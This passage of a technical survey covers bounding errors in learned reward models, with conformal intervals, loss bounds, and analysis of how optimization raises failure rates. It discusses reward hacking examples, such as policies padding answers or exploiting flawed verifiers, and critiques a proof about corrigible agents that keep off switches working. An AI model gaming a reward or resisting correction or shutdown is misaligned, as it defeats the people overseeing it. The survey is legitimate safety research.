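Romano and colleagues instead predict the two ends of the interval directly and then correct them. For a target coverage of 90%, the steps are:

1. Split the human-labelled cases into a training part and a calibration part.
2. On the training part, fit one function for the 5% quantile of the label given the case, and another for the 95% quantile. For the 95% quantile, training charges 0.95 for each unit by which the prediction falls below the label and 0.05 for each unit by which it exceeds it. These charges balance when 95% of labels lie below the prediction.
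3. For each calibration case with label y, compute E = max(lower − y, y − upper). E is positive if the label lies outside the predicted interval and negative if it lies strictly inside.
4. Sort the values of E and take the one at the conformal rank from section 3. Call it Q.
5. For a new case, report the interval from lower − Q to upper + Q.

Suppose the predicted interval for an answer runs from 0.55 to 0.75. A label of 0.80 gives E = 0.05, and a label of 0.70 gives E = −0.05. If Q is 0.03, the corrected interval for a new answer with the same predicted interval runs from 0.52 to 0.78. The interval need not be centred on R̂, so the error bound for the case is the distance from R̂ to the farther end. If R̂ is 0.68, the bound is 0.16. If the original intervals were too wide, Q is negative and the correction narrows them.

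The interval has the same average guarantee as the conformal rule in section 3, even if the quantile functions are poor. If the draws are independent, using the tolerance rank in step 4 adds a confidence level. Both guarantees cover the label, and extending them to R requires the corrections from section 2.

Romano and colleagues compared the methods on eleven standard prediction data sets, none of them about rewards, with 20 random splits of each and a target coverage of 90%. They divided each outcome by its average absolute value to make interval lengths comparable. With neural networks, the average length was 2.16 for a single width, 1.81 for scaled errors and 1.40 for conformalized quantile regression. All three had coverage very close to 90%. Neural-network quantiles without the correction covered 88.5% on average, but Romano and colleagues cite other work in which the coverage of such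 networks ranged from the intended 95% to well below 50%, depending on the tuning.

The method can also control the error rate at each end of the interval separately, which suits a developer who worries mainly about overrated answers. This stronger guarantee raised the average interval length from 1.40 to 1.58. Sesia and Candès (2019), in *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods*, tested another way of combining the same two ideas and found that Romano and colleagues' version typically gives tighter intervals. They also proved that both versions are efficient in large samples under additional assumptions.

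### Uncertainty estimates for reward models

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to learned rewards. Its reward model predicts a series of quantiles of the rating an answer will receive and uses the median as its score. The quantiles divide the scale into segments of equal predicted probability. For each calibration case, the method counts how many neighbouring segments it needs to contain the actual rating, starting from the shortest run of segments. The count at the conformal rank determines how many segments the interval for a new answer includes. The paper proves average coverage for exchangeable cases. Its conditional coverage theorem holds only in the limit of unlimited calibration data, and assumes that the learned quantiles converge to the true ones and that ratings for each answer have a single peak.

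The purpose of the intervals is to make training safer. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces each according to how many standard deviations its score lies above the group's average. In the paper's illustration, a wordy answer that ignores a request for brevity gets a mistaken score of 20, which raises the group's average to 9. A helpful answer with a score of 8 is then below average, so training discourages it. Pan and colleagues multiply each answer's influence by

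signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance)

where the noise variance comes from the width of the answer's interval. An answer whose noise variance equals the signal variance keeps half its influence. Their conversion divides the full width by the normal quantile z, although a normal interval is 2z standard deviations wide. It therefore overstates the noise variance fourfold and suppresses uncertain answers more than the theory calls for.

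The researchers used three data sets to measure the reward model's average error on the half of the test cases about which it was most certain. On HelpSteer, the error was 0.423, compared with 0.458 for conformalized quantile regression and 0.595 for an ordinary model on a random half. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a data set about harmful answers, it was 0.016, compared with 0.206 for the ordinary model. Interval width therefore helps identify where errors are small, though part of the gain may come from better predictions. The paper gives no coverage rates, and its abstract mentions less reward hacking although the experiments involve no policy training. The intervals bound the distance from the data set's rating rather than from R, and for UltraFeedback, the third data set, that rating comes from an AI model.

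Most work on uncertain reward models uses other estimates, such as the disagreement among several models. *RewardUQ* (2026), from researchers at ETH Zurich, compares four of them:

- an ensemble of 20 small networks on top of one language model;
- an ensemble of eight lightly modified copies of the language model;
- random deactivation of parts of a single model, repeated 20 times;
- a Bayesian calculation for the model's last layer.

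Each method gives an interval around the learned reward, and the intervals for two answers imply a range for the probability that people prefer one to the other. The models were trained on three preference collections with about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 pairs, and tested on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with one answer marked as better. The expected calibration error is the average gap, across groups of predictions with similar probabilities, between the group's average prediction and the share of its pairs in which the labels agreed. It was typically below 0.10. The corresponding error for the ends of the ranges was below 0.01 for two representative model sizes and typically below 0.04 overall, but it rose sharply for one ensemble at the largest size, 32 billion parameters. No method was best throughout, and for some methods the starting model mattered more than the method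 itself.

These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. If every pair were given a range from 0 to 1, there would be no error at the ends, so *RewardUQ* also scores how often the two answers' intervals are separate and in the right order. Averaging within groups can also hide pairs whose ranges are wrong in opposite directions. The comparison is with binary preference labels, and the intervals have no conformal guarantee, so they do not provide an ε for the distance from R. Such an estimate could be used as σ̂ in the scaled method, but the developer would still need human scores for calibration.

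The process reward models from section 3 can have a more objective target. *Know What You Don't Know* trains them to predict the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the chance that a given language model will reach the correct answer from the current step. The training labels come from 500 mathematics problems with eight solutions each, with each chance estimated from eight continuations, as in section 3. On problems from the AIME, a harder competition, this training reduced the median prediction's expected calibration error from 0.508 to 0.069 for one language model. On easier problems the reduction was sometimes small, such as from 0.155 to 0.141.

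Low calibration error doesn't guarantee accuracy on individual problems. As the paper notes, a predictor that always returns the average success rate has no calibration error of this kind. The error fell to 0.004 for the weakest language model, which solves 0.4% of the AIME problems at the first attempt, but a predictor could achieve an error that low by returning almost zero every time.

The lower quantile can help decide how many solutions to sample. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a 99% chance of at least one success requires ln(0.01)/ln(1 − p) attempts, which is 44 for p = 0.1 and seven for p = 0.5. If p is 0.1 but is estimated as 0.5, sampling would stop after seven attempts, with only a 52% chance of success. In the experiments, the original scores overestimated p so much that the method usually stopped after one attempt. For one small model on the easier problems, this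 gave 22.8% accuracy. Calibrated scores gave 46.2% using 64% of the maximum of 64 attempts, close to the 47.6% from using all of them.

The paper states its success guarantee for each individual problem, but its proof supports only an average guarantee because it uses conformal coverage averaged over problems. The guarantee bounds a task outcome for one particular language model. Using an answer key removes the raters' shared biases, but the estimate of the chance of success from eight continuations is rough, with a standard deviation of up to 0.18. A response with a correct final answer may also fall short of what a person would reward.

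Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, look for kinds of input on which a reward model becomes less reliable. They apply ten changes to pairs of answers with known preferences. Five affect the prompt, such as typing errors or an irrelevant web link, and five affect the answers, such as synonyms, longer text or translation. For each pair, they compute the probability that the reward model assigns to the labelled preference before and after the change. To test whether the average drop could be due to chance, they repeatedly flip the signs of the differences at random and count how often the result is at least as extreme as the real one. They also adjust for testing many changes at once.

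In an audit of 26 reward models, 22 showed a statistically significant drop in confidence on chat questions under at least one type of change (this count is from the paper's table; the text gives 21). Translating the answers lowered confidence significantly in all 22, and substituting synonyms did so in 20. The models were much more stable on mathematics and code. These patterns suggest that some groups, such as answers in other languages, deserve their own error bounds.

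The researchers then trained policies with five low-risk and five high-risk reward models, once on ordinary data and once on altered data, and had GPT-5 compare the results. The rank correlation between a reward model's risk and its policy's relative performance on altered data was −0.881. This figure is based on only ten models, and choosing them for low or high risk tends to strengthen a correlation.

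Zang and colleagues measure how the reward model's own confidence changes when the text is altered, so their test doesn't bound the distance from a human score or from R. They also assume that the alterations preserve the true preference. That is plausible for adding an irrelevant web link, but expanding two short answers into longer ones could make the worse answer the better one. A reward model can also be confidently wrong and still pass, as long as the alterations don't lower its average confidence.

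## From an error bound on rewards to a bound on an agent's loss

An error of 0.12 on one answer may be tolerable, but an agent that acts many times accumulates errors. The relevant measure is then the value loss η, the difference in true discounted return between the best possible policy and the agent's policy. An error bound ε that holds for every case limits η directly. Bounds computed from a sample allow exceptions, so the limit on η also depends on how often the agent meets them.

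### When the error bound holds everywhere

Let J(π) be the discounted return of policy π under the true reward R, and Ĵ(π) its return when R̂ supplies the scores. Lemma 2 of Brown and colleagues concerns an agent whose policy is optimal for R̂. If R̂ is never more than η(1 − γ)/2 away from R, the agent loses at most η, whatever state it starts from. The proof has three steps:

1. Take any policy and score it with both functions. The policy visits the same states either way, and the scores differ by at most ε at each step. The two returns therefore differ by at most ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ).
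2. Let π̂ be the agent's policy and π* the best policy for R. Because π̂ is optimal for R̂, Ĵ(π*) ≤ Ĵ(π̂).
3. Applying step 1 to both policies gives

J(π*) − ε/(1 − γ) ≤ Ĵ(π*) ≤ Ĵ(π̂) ≤ J(π̂) + ε/(1 − γ)

The loss J(π*) − J(π̂) is therefore at most 2ε/(1 − γ). Setting this bound equal to η and solving for ε gives the lemma's condition.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the largest possible return is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 requires an error of at most 0.005 everywhere, while an error of up to 0.12 everywhere allows a loss of up to 24. For any γ, the limit on the loss is 2ε as a share of the largest return. For a language model that answers once, 2ε is also the safe gap between two scores described in section 4. At ε = 0.5 the limit is 100% of the largest return, which agrees with section 1's finding that such a bound is empty.

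The factor of two is necessary. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that plan with a learned world model, a program that predicts the results of actions. Its two-action example can be adapted to these numbers. Suppose the true rewards are 0.24 and 0, and R̂ gives both actions 0.12. Each error is 0.12, but because the estimates are equal, the agent may choose the worthless action at every step. With γ = 0.99, it then loses exactly 24.

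In the worst case, R̂ is too low for what the best policy does and too high for what the agent does. The errors cancel where the two policies visit the same cases equally often. If the policies share half of their discounted visits, the limit on the loss falls from 24 to 12. If R̂ is 0.12 too high everywhere, the agent loses nothing (section 2).

The lemma also assumes that the agent is exactly optimal for R̂, which a trained neural network rarely is. If the agent's return under R̂ is up to 3 below the best achievable, the limit on its loss rises by 3. The proof doesn't depend on the environment's dynamics, so the same ε covers every environment with the same R and a discount factor no larger than γ.

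### Counting the cases that fail

A quantile bound does not satisfy the lemma's condition. Suppose D gives equal weight to 1,000 state-action pairs, and R̂ is right on 999 of them. On the last one, the true reward is 0 and R̂ gives 1. The claim from section 1 then holds with ε = 0 and α = 0.001, which is far stronger than anything the running example supports. But if the agent can repeat the misjudged action forever, and the best alternative earns 0.9 per step, an agent that is optimal for R̂ repeats the misjudged action and loses a return of 90.

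The lemma's proof can be repaired by counting visits. Give a visit at step t the weight γᵗ, so that the weights add up to 1/(1 − γ). For a given policy, let a be the share of this weight that falls on failing cases, and let B be the largest possible error. The error is at most B on the failing cases and at most ε on the others, so

|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ ((1 − a)ε + aB)/(1 − γ) ≤ (ε + aB)/(1 − γ)

Using this in place of step 1 for both policies gives

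loss ≤ (2ε + (a_agent + a_best)B)/(1 − γ)

Zhu and colleagues prove a related result for tasks with a fixed number of steps. Their result also weights each error by how often the policy itself encounters it.

In the running example, ε is 0.12, α is 0.05 and B is 1. If both policies met failing cases 5% of the time, the limit on the loss would be 34. Each further percentage point in the agent's share of failing cases adds 1 to the limit, so at 71% it reaches 100 and no longer rules out any loss. The calibration set limits α, the share of failing cases under D, whereas a is the share under the policy's own visits. Section 7 explains how far optimization can push a above α.

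A developer can make the two shares match for one fixed policy by sampling the cases that policy visits. The developer stops the run after each step with probability 1 − γ and labels the case on which it stopped. This samples cases in proportion to their discounted weight and takes about 100 steps per case when γ = 0.99. The developer must fix both R̂ and the policy before sampling.

If people can label those cases, however, they can estimate the policy's return more directly by dividing the average true reward of 1,000 such cases by 1 − γ. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that this estimate overstates the return by more than 3.9 points out of 100 is at most 5%, provided that the labels are right on average. With ε = 0.12 and a = 0.05, the same policy's value under R̂ can be wrong by up to 17 points. An error bound is therefore most useful for policies that nobody can sample yet, including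 the best one.

The best policy is unknown, so its share of failing cases is unknown too. Zhu and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing a candidate policy with a known reference policy. The candidate is certainly better than the reference if its predicted advantage exceeds the sum of the two policies' possible errors. If 5% of cases fail for each policy in the running example, the predicted advantage would have to exceed 34. This comparison doesn't show that the candidate is close to the best policy.

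They also calibrate the comparisons themselves. They measure the difference between the predicted and true advantage for a set of past comparisons, then apply the split conformal rule from section 3 to these differences. An agent adopts a candidate only if its predicted advantage exceeds the resulting bound plus a margin for estimation error. The probability that a comparison leads the agent to adopt a candidate no better than the reference is then at most α plus the probability that the estimation margin fails.

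That probability covers all comparisons, including those in which the agent keeps the reference. If α is 0.05 and the agent adopts 10% of candidates, up to half of the adopted ones could be no better than the reference. In simulations with 11,520 requests, checking the margin reduced harmful use of the model's predictions from 5.10% to 0.30%. These simulations had 16 states and four actions, so the researchers could compute the true returns exactly, which is impossible when the true reward is a human judgment.

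### Probably approximately aligned policies

Berdoz and Wattenhofer start from the loss instead of the reward error. In their setting, an AI system makes decisions for a society, and the reward aggregates how satisfied the society's members are with the resulting state. From any given state, a "probably approximately aligned" policy (section 1) loses at most η of welfare with probability at least 1 − δ.

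The system constructs such a policy by planning. Before each decision, it uses a world model to simulate possible futures and asks a random sample of people how satisfied they would be. It uses the answers to estimate each action's Q-value, the expected return from taking that action now and acting optimally afterwards. It then takes the action with the highest estimate.

The number of people the system must ask depends on how it combines their satisfaction into a measure of welfare. A moderate sample may be enough if welfare is the average satisfaction. But if welfare is the satisfaction of the worst-off person, a sample of n out of N people misses that person with probability 1 − n/N, so the system may have to ask almost everyone.

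Suppose that for any state and action, the estimated Q-value is within e of the true one with probability at least 1 − p. Let V be the difference between the largest and smallest possible return. Berdoz and Wattenhofer give two bounds:

- for any number of steps k, the loss is at most 2e/(1 − γ) + γᵏV, with probability at least 1 − 2kp;
- the loss is at most (2e + 2pV)/(1 − γ), with certainty.

The first bound requires accurate estimates for k steps and assumes the worst case after that. The second averages over the possible estimates and counts each failure as an error of the full range V. With γ = 0.99, V = 100 and e = 0.04, the first keeps the loss below 10 with 95% confidence if k = 390 and p is at most 0.000064. The second limits the average loss to 10 if p = 0.0001. At p = 0.05, the second bound is 1,008, about ten times the largest possible loss. Failures raise the bound this much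 because an error in a Q-value can span all future rewards rather than the reward for a single step.

For the same reason, these bounds are a poor way to turn a reward error into a bound on loss. An error of 0.12 in every reward can shift a Q-value by 0.12/(1 − γ) = 12, and with e = 12, either bound allows a loss of 2,400. Lemma 2 gives a bound of 24 for the same agent, because it uses the fact that all the Q-values come from one reward function for which the agent is optimal.

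The second bound also requires a new estimate at every step, because its proof takes the agent's decisions one at a time and averages over a newly drawn estimate at each. This assumption can hold for a planner that runs new simulations and asks a new sample of people every time. But a learned reward is estimated once, in training, and then fails on the same cases whenever they recur.

Suppose an agent always faces the same choice between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0, with γ = 0.99. With probability 0.001, its estimate ranks the worthless action higher, and otherwise the estimate is exact. The second bound is then 20. If the agent draws a new estimate at each step, it chooses wrongly about once in 1,000 steps and loses 0.1 on average. If it draws one estimate and keeps it, it has a 0.1% chance of choosing wrongly forever and losing 100. The average loss is still 0.1, but the loss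 can exceed the limit of 20 that supposedly holds with certainty. The first bound also has a problem with fixed functions, because it assumes that the chance of a bad estimate stays the same wherever the agent goes, but a fixed function's errors can lead the agent towards states where the function is wrong.

Using the failure rate α as p in these formulas is therefore a mistake. The bound with failing cases avoids it because a counts every repeated visit. In the single-choice example, a is 1 for the agent that is misled forever.

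The proof has another gap, which affects new estimates too. It allows for a failure in only two estimates, one for the best action and one for the action the agent takes. But the agent takes the action with the highest estimate, and that estimate may be highest because it is wrong. Suppose one action is worth 90 and 99 others are worth nothing, and each worthless action has an independent 1% chance of being estimated at 100. The probability that at least one is estimated at 100 is 1 − 0.99⁹⁹, or 63%, and the agent then takes a worthless action. The proof allows for a failure probability of only 2p, which is 2% here. Replacing 2p with p times the number of actions closes the gap. The main result, that such policies exist, should still hold, because p falls exponentially with the number of simulations.

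The requirement on the world model is harder to meet. The theorem limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, between the true and predicted distributions of next states. With welfare between 0 and 1, this divergence must be below η²(1 − γ)⁶/8, which is about 10⁻¹¹ for γ = 0.99 and η = 10. The model's probability for any event could then be wrong by at most about 2.5 in a million.

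Berdoz and Wattenhofer accept that this is unrealistic and propose a weaker guarantee, the "safe" policy. A filter blocks any action after which even the best policy might be unable to reach a chosen level of welfare. The filter can be added to any policy, but it may block every action if the world model is inaccurate.

### The price of a bound on every case

Lemma 2 needs a bound without exceptions, and one way to get it is to rate every case many times. Suppose there are m state-action pairs, and n independent raters score each one between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the average for one pair is off by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). The chance that any of the m averages is off by that much is at most m times as large, which is called a union bound. Keeping the total below δ requires

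n ≥ ln(2m/δ)/(2ε²)

The table applies this to 1,000 pairs, with 95% confidence and γ = 0.99. The developer uses the averages themselves as R̂.

| Permitted loss, out of 100 | Error allowed everywhere | Ratings per pair | Ratings in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | about 212,000 | 212 million |
| 10 | 0.05 | 2,120 | 2.1 million |
| 24 | 0.12 | 368 | 368,000 |
| 50 | 0.25 | 85 | 85,000 |

At ten seconds each, the ratings in the first row would take one person working 2,000 hours a year almost 300 years. Hoeffding's inequality gives a conservative count. If the ratings of each pair have a standard deviation of 0.2 and their averages are roughly normal, about 26,000 ratings per pair are enough for the first row. Neither count accounts for mistakes that the raters share (section 2).

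The number of ratings needed per pair grows slowly with the number of pairs. Having a million pairs instead of 1,000 would raise the ratings per pair in the first row from 212,000 to 350,000, for a total of 350 billion. A language model has too many possible answers to rate them all, so a bound that covers every answer needs a further assumption of the kind described in section 1.

In return, the bound holds for every policy at once. A developer who has established it can optimize an agent against the averages as hard as possible without invalidating the bound, because the averages are not badly wrong on any pair.

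The audit of a world model by Zhu and colleagues works in the same way, but it measures how the environment behaves and takes the rewards as known. In a task with N states and m state-action pairs, the auditor tries each pair n times in the real environment and records the next state. With probability at least 1 − δ, the observed frequencies are within

√( (N ln 2 + ln(4m/δ)) / (2n) )

of the true probabilities for every pair and every set of next states. Compared with the formula for ratings, the main addition is the term N ln 2, because the audit estimates a whole distribution for each pair instead of one average. With 100 states and ten actions, a margin of 0.005 requires about 1.6 million trials per pair, over seven times as many as the 212,000 ratings.

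Errors in the predicted transitions can also change a policy's return more than errors in the rewards. Over H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, an error of 0.005 in every reward changes the return by at most 0.005H. The same error in the transition probabilities can change it by up to 0.005 × H(H − 1)/2, because a wrong transition affects every later step. For H = 100, these limits are 0.5 and 24.75. Lemma 2 covers only reward errors, so the loss bound for an agent that plans with a learned world model also needs to allow for transition errors.

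The audit takes mn trials however many policies the developer compares afterwards, and the developer may choose those policies after seeing the results. In one experiment, a single audit of 664 trials was enough for 200 comparisons, while separate tests would have taken 350,400 trials. The general formula does not give such a low number for the paper's worlds with 16 states and four actions. In those worlds, 664 trials would be about ten per state-action pair and would leave a margin close to 1, the largest possible, while a margin of 0.05 would take about 250,000 trials. The experiment must have used a smaller task or a tighter calculation.

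Most of these ratings would still be needed with better statistical methods. Zhu and colleagues prove that detecting an advantage half as large requires about four times as many samples under any method, and their simulations closely match this. For the same reason, reducing the permitted loss from 10 to 1 in the table of ratings multiplies the number of ratings needed by 100.

### A safety proof that assumes such a bound

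*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) assumes an error bound that holds in every case. A corrigible agent lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi's agent maximizes a weighted sum of five scores: waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and performing its task. The weights are far enough apart that success at the task can't compensate for a safety violation.

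The argument for learned scores resembles Lemma 2. Each time the agent acts without approval, waiting instead would have raised the true weighted sum by at least a margin Δ₁. An agent whose sum is close to the maximum can't have missed many such gains, so it must rarely act without approval. The same reasoning gives margins Δ₂ for lies and Δ₃ for irreversible effects. If the agent is within c of the maximum and the learned sum is within ε of the true one on every history of events, the theorem for a single round gives

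probability of a violation ≤ (c + 4ε)(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃)

The theorem defines c by the true sum, which makes the term 4ε unnecessary, because errors in the learned sum don't matter if the agent is already within c of the true maximum. It is more realistic to assume that the agent is within c of the maximum of the learned sum. Lemma 2's argument then adds 2ε, so the theorem's 4ε is still enough.

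The abstract describes the scores as learned to a small mean-squared error, but the theorems assume a limit on the largest error over all histories, which a small mean-squared error doesn't guarantee. For example, a mean-squared error of 0.0001 is compatible with an error of 1 on one history in 10,000, and that history could be the one in which disabling the off switch looks attractive. The weights make this worse, because each score's error is multiplied by that score's weight in the sum, and approval has the largest weight.

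Over several rounds, 4ε becomes 4ε/(1 − γ). The margins must also outweigh anything the agent could gain later by violating a rule now, so each must exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is the largest reward possible in one round. According to the appendix, suitable weights exist for γ below 1/3 at best, and for larger γ it suggests limiting the rewards. But the order of the weights requires γ to be below 1/9, because M is more than four times the smallest of the four safety weights and Δ₃ is at most that weight.

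A small γ creates a different problem, because the theorem divides the error in round t by γᵗ. It does so because later rounds count so little toward the agent's total that misbehaving in them barely lowers it. At γ = 0.05, adding these terms over five rounds multiplies the bound by about 168,000. Even if the agent optimizes perfectly and each margin exceeds its minimum by 1, keeping the probability of a violation below 5% requires an ε of about 2 × 10⁻⁸. With only 1,000 histories and scores between 0 and 1, the formula for ratings would then require about 10¹⁶ ratings of each history.

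## How optimizing the learned reward raises the failure rate

The loss bound in section 6 depends on a, the share of failing cases among those the agent meets, but a calibration set limits only α, the share of failing cases under D. Optimization pushes a above α because it makes cases with high learned rewards more common, including those that score highly only because R̂ overestimates their reward.

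*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Suppose that R̂ overrates answers with needless apologies, and that one answer in 1,000 contains one. A calibration set of 1,000 answers includes about one such answer, which hardly affects ε. But a policy trained against R̂ can learn to apologize needlessly every time, which makes every answer a failing case.

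In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model for legal reasoning was trained on a reward that favoured surface features such as length. Over about 15,000 reward calls, this reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero. The answers grew by an average of 87 words, and many reached the length limit. *CriticHack* (2026), a study of learned rewards for robots, cites evidence that even a reward model's accuracy at ranking answers imperfectly predicts behaviour after optimization. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares the problem to adaptive data analysis, in which earlier results influence what the analyst tests next.

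### Three limits on the new failure rate

If R̂ is frozen and users' questions stay the same, the set of failing cases is fixed, and optimization changes only how often the policy produces them.

The density ratio of a case is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under D. If no case has a ratio above C, adding up the probabilities of the failing cases gives

a = Σ new(x) ≤ C × Σ old(x) ≤ Cα

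With C = 10, a failure rate of 1% can rise to at most 10%. This limit holds with the same confidence as the original claim, and it covers every policy within the ratio at once, even one the developer chose after looking at the calibration errors.

Keeping a at 5% with C = 10 requires α = 0.5%. In the running example, the tolerance rule then selects the 999th smallest error, so ε rises from 0.12 to somewhere between 0.27 and 0.41. A useful C is also hard to guarantee for long answers. If training makes each of an answer's 200 tokens (words or parts of words) 5% more probable, the whole answer becomes about 17,000 times as probable.

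Best-of-N selection is a simple optimizer for which C is known. It draws N answers from the original model and returns the one with the highest learned reward. In the worst case, every failing answer scores higher than every sound one. The selected answer is then sound only if all N are, so

a = 1 − (1 − α)^N

| Failure rate α | N = 4 | N = 10 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 40% | 99% |
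| 1% | 3.9% | 9.6% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Sriraman and Block (2026) point out in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that best-of-N never has a density ratio above N. The first limit therefore gives Nα, which is almost the same when Nα is small.

The formula assumes that every question has the same failure rate. If the rate varies, the limit is lower. In section 5's example, 1% of answers fail on easy questions and 41% on hard ones, for an average of 5%. With N = 10, the limit is 19%, compared with 40% if every question had a 5% failure rate.

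The third limit relies on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from section 6, with which developers often measure how far training has moved a language model. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, define it as the average logarithm of the density ratio over the new policy's answers:

KL = E over new answers [ ln( new(x) / old(x) ) ]

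With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A policy that doubles the probability of half its former answers and stops giving the rest has moved by ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

To turn this into a limit on failures, divide all cases into two groups, failing and sound. Merging cases into groups never increases the divergence, because it discards the differences within each group. This is the data processing inequality. If the policy has moved by at most K nats, the divergence between the two groups' old and new shares is therefore also at most K:

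a ln(a/α) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − α)) ≤ K

The limit on the failure rate is the largest a that satisfies this condition. For α = 0.01 and K = 1, it is about 0.357, where the two terms are 1.28 and −0.28 and sum to 1. A divergence of 1 nat can thus raise a failure rate of 1% to about 36%.

| Failure rate α | 0.1 nats | 1 nat | 3 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 56% | 100% |
| 1% | 8% | 36% | 77% |
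| 0.1% | 3.7% | 22% | 53% |

Reducing α from 1% to 0.1% lowers the limit at 1 nat only from 36% to 22%. The divergence is an average, so limiting it still allows a few cases to have very large density ratios.

*Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) uses the same two-outcome calculation to keep prediction intervals valid when future data may differ from the calibration data. It takes a higher quantile of the calibration errors, at a level that depends only on the target coverage and the size of the shift. To keep the failure rate at 5% after a shift of 0.1 nats, the rate before the shift must be at most 0.27%, which requires about 1,100 calibration cases. For a shift of 1 nat, it must be at most about four in 100 billion, which is too low for any developer to verify by sampling.

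For best-of-N, Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL divergence is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N, a formula that earlier papers had treated as exact. With N = 4 this is 0.64 nats. A KL limit of that size allows a 1% failure rate to rise to 26%, although the exact worst case for best-of-4 is 3.9%. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives corresponding limits for the Rényi divergences, a family that includes KL and can give more weight to large density ratios.

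Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further than best-of-N does. The training curves in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reach divergences of about 80 nats. At 80 nats, the KL limit is 100% unless α is below about 10⁻³⁵.

### Why the actual rise can be smaller

All three limits cover the worst case, in which the optimizer favours every failing answer over every sound one. But R̂ can also fail by underrating an answer by more than ε, and optimization makes such answers rarer. If half of a 1% failure rate comes from underrated answers that are never selected, the worst-case failure rate for N = 100 falls from 63% to 39%.

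Overrated answers may also score too low to win. If an answer is worth 0.1 and scores 0.5, its error is well above 0.12, but it loses to a good answer that scores 0.9. If failures are equally common at every score, best-of-N leaves the failure rate at α. The rate can fall if R̂ is most accurate on the best answers.

The calibration set gives some evidence about how much optimization will raise the failure rate, since it includes the learned scores of the failing cases. If most failures have low scores, mild optimization should do little harm. The evidence is much weaker for stronger optimization. Best-of-100 selection draws mainly on the top 1% or so of scores, which is about ten cases in a calibration set of 1,000.

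### How much selection is too much

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse the trade-off in best-of-N. They measure the quality of R̂ by its mean squared error on the original model's answers, written here as e². They compare the selected answer with that of some better policy, and define coverage as that policy's average density ratio relative to the original model. High values mean that the original model seldom produces the better policy's answers. With rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the loss is at most

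coverage/N + e√N

As N grows, the first term falls because the sample is more likely to include a good answer, and the second rises because the sample is also more likely to include an overrated one. The best N makes the loss proportional to e^(2/3), and Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N can't do better in general. A loss proportional to e is the best that any method can guarantee. When e is 0.001, e^(2/3) is 0.01, which is ten times e.

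They propose a method that does achieve this rate. It gives higher probability to answers with higher learned rewards but limits how much any answer's probability can increase, so its guarantee does not worsen as N grows.

In one experiment, the language model Phi-3-Mini answered school mathematics problems, and the researchers used a reward model to select the best of 8,192 answers (best-of-N). With a small reward model, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the original model, while the new method raised it by 0.9%. With a larger reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and the new method by 12.4%. Across three tasks and four reward models, best-of-N did slightly better in four of the twelve comparisons, even though the researchers had tuned the new method but not N.

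Sriraman and Block reach a more favourable conclusion about best-of-N by measuring its win rate, the probability that the selected answer is better than a random one from the original model. They measure the error in R̂ by the share of answer pairs it ranks differently from R. Under these measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. The conclusions differ partly because a win rate doesn't reflect how much worse a losing answer is. A rare, disastrous answer can greatly reduce the average reward but counts as only one lost comparison.

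Too large an N still does harm under this measure. Sriraman and Block therefore suggest choosing at random among the top 1/M of the N answers, which keeps the density ratio at or below M however large N is. If α is 1%, choosing from the top tenth of 100 answers limits the failure rate to 10%, compared with 63% for choosing the single best. R̂ still scores the chosen answer above a random one about 95% of the time, compared with 99% for the single best.

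### Flawed verifiers against an exact one

Experiments on reward hacking usually lack an exact true reward. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) introduces a task that has one. A program allows or blocks an AI agent's action based on ten features, such as the tool and the user's role, and a language model has to explain each decision by citing the features responsible. There are only 124,416 combinations of feature values, so an exact verifier can identify the responsible features. The true reward is high if the model cites these features and no others.

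The researchers then made flawed versions of the verifier. Before training, they tested each version on explanations with known true rewards and recorded how often it preferred the worse of two explanations, which they call the selection error, and whether it overrated or underrated explanations on average. They trained a four-billion-parameter model on each version for 150 steps and scored every output with the exact verifier.

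The starting model had a true reward of 0.731. Training on the exact reward raised this to an average of 0.871 over two runs. One flawed verifier checked only whether the cited features were sufficient to determine the decision, so it did not penalize citing extra features. After training on this verifier, the model cited more features, in one case eight when three were enough. The flawed verifier's score reached 0.940, but the true reward fell to 0.667.

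Another flawed verifier rewarded the model for citing relevant features but did not penalize it for citing irrelevant ones. The verifier's average error was 0.090 before training, but by the end of training it gave 0.974 to explanations worth 0.692, an error of 0.282. The two errors are not directly comparable, because the test before training used constructed explanations instead of the model's own.

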